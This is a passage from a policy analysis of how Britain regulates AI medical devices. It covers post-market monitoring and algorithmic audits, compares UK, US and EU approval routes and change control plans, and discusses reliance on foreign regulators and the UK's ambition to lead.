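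In Recommendation 8 of its 2022 report, the Council asked the NHS, regulators and manufacturers to make monitoring proactive, systematic and "an essential condition of deployment". It suggested a medical algorithmic audit, a method Denniston had developed with Xiaoxuan Liu and other researchers. The auditors first list the ways a program could fail at its clinical task, what might cause each failure and how badly it could hurt a patient. They then look for patterns in the program's actual errors, compare results between groups of patients and test deliberately difficult cases. For the retinal program, they might discover that most missed cases come from one model of camera or from eyes with cataracts, even if the program's average performance looks fine.

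An audit is slower and more expensive than a chart, since it needs clinicians, data specialists and reliable diagnoses to compare with the program's answers, but the maker can learn from it what to fix. The Council also wanted approved bodies to pass all their performance and safety data to the MHRA, which would hold it centrally. The MHRA might then see a pattern in faults that looked like bad luck at a single hospital. The Council also proposed systems for improving models inside the NHS's secure data environments, which would let makers act on what they learned without taking patients' records away.

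The Commission's proposals four years later address similar issues and put more pressure on makers. According to HTN, the Commission recommended regular performance reports, a process for makers to report that a device is getting worse, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme. In the call for evidence, 65 percent of respondents had said that post-market surveillance needed more work.

The Commission's proposed fines could help or harm monitoring, depending on what triggers them. A company that expects a fine whenever its figures look bad has a reason not to collect them. Regulators should save the heaviest penalties for companies that fail to monitor or hide what they find.

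The MHRA's published proposals also include a searchable public record of adverse incidents. This would give patients far more information than the present register does, but bare counts could mislead. A product with 40 reports from a hundred careful hospitals may be safer than one with none from three hospitals that rarely report anything. The entries should therefore show how widely each device is used and which version was involved, because an error in version 3 may be irrelevant to version 5.

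### Who does the work

The Commission wants to divide responsibility among makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts would set out the maker's and the provider's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted by HTN).

For the retinal program, the maker should tell hospitals about every new version, and hospitals should tell the maker about new cameras or a different mix of patients, because each knows about changes that the other can't see. But contracts give weak protection to small providers, since a GP practice has little power to bargain with a large software company. Standard NHS terms would help. Contracts between makers and providers also don't protect someone who buys a diagnostic app at home. The commissioners discussed this problem in December 2025,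 according to the minutes of the National AI Commission.

The main objection is that hospitals lack the people and systems to do their share. According to the MHRA, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, welcomed the Commission's report but said that "the real test" would be whether the NHS could implement and monitor AI at the scale now needed. The Commission's readiness toolkit partly addresses this. Besides the self-assessment, it would give hospitals that shared their methods and risk controls access to a collection of what others had tried. This could mean that a hospital would not have to design its own checks for a program that many others already use.

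The toolkit is much less useful to a hospital that has nobody to run the checks. Managers there may learn from the toolkit that they need a data analyst, but they probably know that already. Some of the work also has to happen on site. According to ai@cam, the practices that develop on wards and in clinics depend on local knowledge and professional judgement as well as technical skill.

The regulator also has a capacity problem. When the government replied to the 2022 report, it said that the MHRA was expanding its capacity in AI "within existing resources", according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). Regular performance reports from hundreds of products would do little to protect patients if nobody had time to read them. The Airlock team recommended that the MHRA secure enough staff for any extra surveillance work.

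If monitoring were an essential condition of deployment, hospitals that couldn't do it would have to go without the device. These hospitals are likely to have the fewest specialists, and their patients may have the most to gain from a good retinal program. It would be fairer to fund pooled checks and audits nationally and make each hospital responsible only for the weekly chart and for reporting its own changes.

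## How the UK approach compares with the American and European ones

The maker of the retinal program will probably want to sell it in the United States and the European Union as well as in Britain. In the United States, a government agency would review it. In the EU, as in Britain, an outside organisation would review it and charge the maker a fee.

### The American routes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for devices that need its review, and most AI devices take the one called 510(k). The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective. Tests on stored images are often enough for software that reads scans, so many of these products reach hospitals without a trial on new patients. If each maker compares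 its product with the one before, the latest may have little in common with the one that was tested thoroughly.

De Novo is for new devices with low or moderate risk and no predicate. In 2018, after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the photograph. Later retinal programs could use IDx-DR as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, and their makers have to show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials. Few AI products take this route.

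Some software avoids all three, because the FDA exempts many low-risk devices from review. In 2016 Congress also took some decision-support software out of device law, provided clinicians can check the basis of its advice. The 2016 exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the retinal program wouldn't qualify. Like Britain's treatment of transcription tools, the exemption relies on busy clinicians doing the checking.

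In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can make changes that follow an approved plan without a new submission. In its final guidance, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for retraining, testing and release, and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined benefits and risks of several changes. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer with a vague plan is unlikely to get it approved.

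### The European rules

The EU's equivalent of an approved body is a notified body, usually a private company that a member state has designated. The main EU law, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since May 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is generally at least Class IIa, so a notified body has to assess it. UK MDR 2002 is based on older EU directives that lacked this rule, so a maker might declare a diagnostic program to be Class I in Great Britain but need a notified body's certificate to sell it in the EU.

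To get that certificate, the maker writes a clinical evaluation, which uses published studies, its own tests or new trials to show that the device performs as claimed. The maker can then put the CE mark, the sign of European approval, on the product.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties. An AI device is "high-risk" under the Act if a notified body has to assess it under the MDR. The maker of a high-risk device must manage the quality of the training data, keep logs and design the device for human oversight, and the notified body checks this in the same assessment. These duties were originally due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly. On either timetable, the duties do not bind device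 makers in December 2026.

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) says changes don't count as substantial if the maker fixed them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This exception doesn't extend to the MDR, which has separate rules on changes and doesn't provide for change plans, although the European Commission's proposal of December 2025 would introduce them.

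### Four questions compared

Much of what people describe as the UK approach is not yet law, so current law and proposals need to be compared separately. The draft regulations of May 2026 would bring British rules closer to the MDR, with stricter evidence requirements and new classification rules, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The Commission's proposals go further but are less definite.

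| | Britain: law in force | Britain: drafted or proposed | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the device? | An approved body, but generally nobody outside the company for Class I | Outside review for some products now in Class I (Commission) | The FDA, unless the device is exempt | A notified body for Class IIa and above |
| What evidence? | Documents showing that it meets the essential requirements | Stricter requirements (draft regulations); more evidence from real use (Commission) | Equivalence to a predicate, or direct evidence of safety and effectiveness | A clinical evaluation, plus the AI Act's duties once they apply |
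| How are planned changes approved? | Case by case | An approved body approves a plan (draft regulations) | The FDA approves a plan | The AI Act allows for changes fixed in advance; the MDR has no change plans |
| Is supervised early use possible? | Mainly in clinical investigations | Staged authorisation (Commission) | In clinical investigations and an FDA pilot | In clinical investigations; certificates can also carry restrictions |

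Staged authorisation has less precedent abroad than the other proposals. Article 56 of the MDR provides part of what the Commission wants by letting a notified body restrict a device to certain groups of patients or require follow-up studies. In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO, in which selected makers of digital devices for chronic conditions can ask to supply them before authorisation while they collect data.

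### A model retrained every quarter

The maker of the retinal program might sell it in all three markets and want to retrain it every quarter on new photographs without changing its purpose.

In the United States, the maker files a change plan with its first 510(k), and the FDA reviews the program and the plan together. Each quarter the maker follows the plan's protocol, keeps the test results in its own files and, if the new version passes, releases it without prior FDA review. The maker needs a new review to add glaucoma detection, train in a way the plan doesn't allow or significantly change the plan itself. Without a plan, the maker has to judge every quarter whether the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and file a new 510(k) if so. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, so its decision on one version would arrive at about the time the next was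 ready.

In the EU, the maker describes the retraining and its limits in the technical documentation for the first assessment, and the notified body decides whether to accept them. Once the AI Act's duties apply, retraining within those limits should not trigger a new assessment under the Act. The MDR still requires the maker to take substantial changes to the notified body, which may want to examine some of the four versions a year. A maker that complies with the Act could therefore still have to wait for a decision under the MDR.

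In Britain, who has to approve a retrained program depends on how the program reached the market. If an approved body assessed it, any retraining that counts as significant currently has to go back to that body. Under the draft regulations, retraining within a plan the body had approved would not require full re-certification, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. If the program is sold under a CE mark, the European notified body decides, and a British plan would probably make little difference. If the maker declared the program Class I, nobody outside the company has to approve any version.

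### The case for light legislation

In Recommendation 3 of its 2022 report, the Council called for a "legislatively light" framework that relied mostly on standards and guidance. It argued that legislation can't keep pace with AI, while regulators can revise guidance as they learn. It wanted the rules for AI to be part of those for medical software, with special treatment only for risks distinctive to AI. Some people it consulted worried about a single AI law for every sector, on the EU's model, and the Council welcomed the government's decision not to have one.

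The report's international annex is a weak basis for comparison. It covers the United States, Canada, Australia and Europe, but mostly lists what their regulators were planning in 2022. It describes American change plans as a voluntary proposal, but Congress legislated for them a month later. It also wrongly names the European Medicines Agency as the body that evaluates devices in the EU, when notified bodies do most of that work. Its account of third-party certification in America appears to describe an FDA scheme for imported food.

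Events since 2022 have partly supported the Council. The EU began to revise the AI Act's treatment of medical devices before the main duties applied to any of them, which suggests that detailed legislation dates quickly. But guidance cannot excuse a maker from an assessment that the law requires, so change plans needed legislation in Britain too. The Council also acknowledged the risk that makers could dispute guidance, leaving the courts to decide what the law means. Merron accepted the recommendation in 2025 and described the planned legal changes for software and AI as "light-touch", but the draft regulations now look heavier than that for device makers in general.

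### How far Britain accepts foreign approvals

The Council expected Britain to work with other countries. In Recommendation 14, it wanted the MHRA to have the resources to help write international standards, particularly through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators that the MHRA joined as a full member in 2022. It also supported programmes in which several countries would recognise a single audit of a manufacturer or, eventually, a single review of a device. Merron accepted this and pointed out that the MHRA co-chairs the forum's working group on AI.

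Recommendation 15 was about reliance on foreign regulators. The MHRA could use a foreign regulator's assessment but still make its own decision on each product, or it could go further and recognise the foreign approval outright. The Council wanted Britain to start by recognising approvals from places such as the United States and the EU without waiting for them to do the same, because this would be quicker and would help patients get imported devices. Mutual recognition would take longer but would also help British exporters. The Council's condition was that the foreign system be at least as robust as the British one and place equal emphasis on equity and preventing AI bias.

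Britain now accepts European approvals on roughly these terms. In autumn 2026 the government confirmed that it would recognise CE-marked devices indefinitely, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). More than 90 percent of the devices registered in the UK carry the mark. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the existing arrangements accept most of them only until June 2028, or June 2030 if they comply with the newer EU regulations. The government therefore still has to put its promise into law.

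FDA authorisation alone doesn't yet give a device access to the British market. The draft regulations would create a reliance route that lets makers of devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia obtain a certificate without the UKCA mark, Britain's own sign of approval. Latham & Watkins expect the route to open in 2028. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it doesn't include the EU, because the government has dealt with CE marks separately. The lawyer Rory Trust writes in *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* that the government originally planned to exclude software but changed its mind. The MHRA has said that only "specific software" that meets British equivalence criteria will qualify.

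Northern Ireland, unlike Great Britain, follows the MDR under the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU. A device needs a CE mark to be sold there, and a UKCA mark alone is not enough. The draft regulations' change plans and reliance certificates apply only in Great Britain, so a hospital in Belfast could not buy the retinal program on the basis of either. The AI Act is a new law, so the UK and the EU would generally have to agree before it applied in Northern Ireland.

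Relying on other countries' reviews also means accepting the gaps in them. The FDA might clear a retinal program using photographs of American patients, taken with American clinics' cameras, and a comparison with an older product that had its own limitations. Reed Smith lists several British requirements that would still apply, including English labelling, a unique device identifier and a UK representative, but none of these would show whether the program works on patients in Bradford. The MHRA might find that out if it uses the equivalence criteria to ask for results by ethnic group and evidence from settings like the NHS. Otherwise Britain would be accepting the "safety on average" that the Council warned against.

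The case for relying on foreign regulators is still good. The UK government's *Statement of policy intent* argues that avoiding duplicate assessments would free regulators and manufacturers to concentrate on more innovative products. If the MHRA spent less time repeating the FDA's work, it could spend more time checking how devices perform in British hospitals, which no foreign regulator will do.

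### Whether the UK can lead

Denniston said in the MHRA's announcement of the Commission's report that the report's recommendations were meant to help the UK "lead the world" in showing how to regulate AI in healthcare and use it responsibly.

The UK has mostly followed other countries so far. If the draft regulations take effect in June 2027 as planned, British law on change plans will arrive about four and a half years after the American law. The Commission also wants a searchable public record of adverse incidents. The 2022 annex described one in Australia, and the FDA has had its own for many years.

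Britain will find it harder to lead because it accounts for only a few percent of the world's spending on medical devices. A maker that has to choose will usually design its product for American or European rules, and separate British rules add costs without adding many customers. Gerard Hanratty of the law firm Browne Jacobson told Healthcare Today that bureaucracy and regulatory complexity since Brexit had fragmented investment and reduced the involvement of smaller companies. His firm advises such companies, but the complaint is plausible.

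Indefinite recognition of the CE mark removes much of that cost, but gives makers less reason to use the British route. A company in Birmingham that gets a CE mark can sell in Germany, Belfast and London, while a UKCA mark covers only Great Britain. The company would choose the British route only for something it couldn't get elsewhere, such as earlier supervised use or quicker decisions on updates. Staged authorisation therefore matters more to the UK's claim to lead than change plans, which the Americans already have.

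The UK's main advantage is the NHS. The 2022 report listed a shared health service and its data among the strengths that could make the UK the "go to" place for medical AI. A maker could in principle test the retinal program in very different hospitals under one set of terms and follow the patients for years. But the UK has four health services, and techUK's complaint about repeated local checks suggests that makers often can't deal with even the English one as a single customer.

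The AI Airlock is a smaller advantage. It is a sandbox specifically for medical devices, but the AI Act requires EU member states to set up sandboxes too. The Airlock takes only a few products at a time, so other countries benefit mostly from what the MHRA publishes about those products.

The MHRA may do better to influence foreign regulators than to attract companies away from them. The Council suggested that clear public reporting of British decisions could help regulators in poorer countries, who could reuse the assessments. They would need to know what each device was for, but as of 2025 the government had no plans to make manufacturers publish that.
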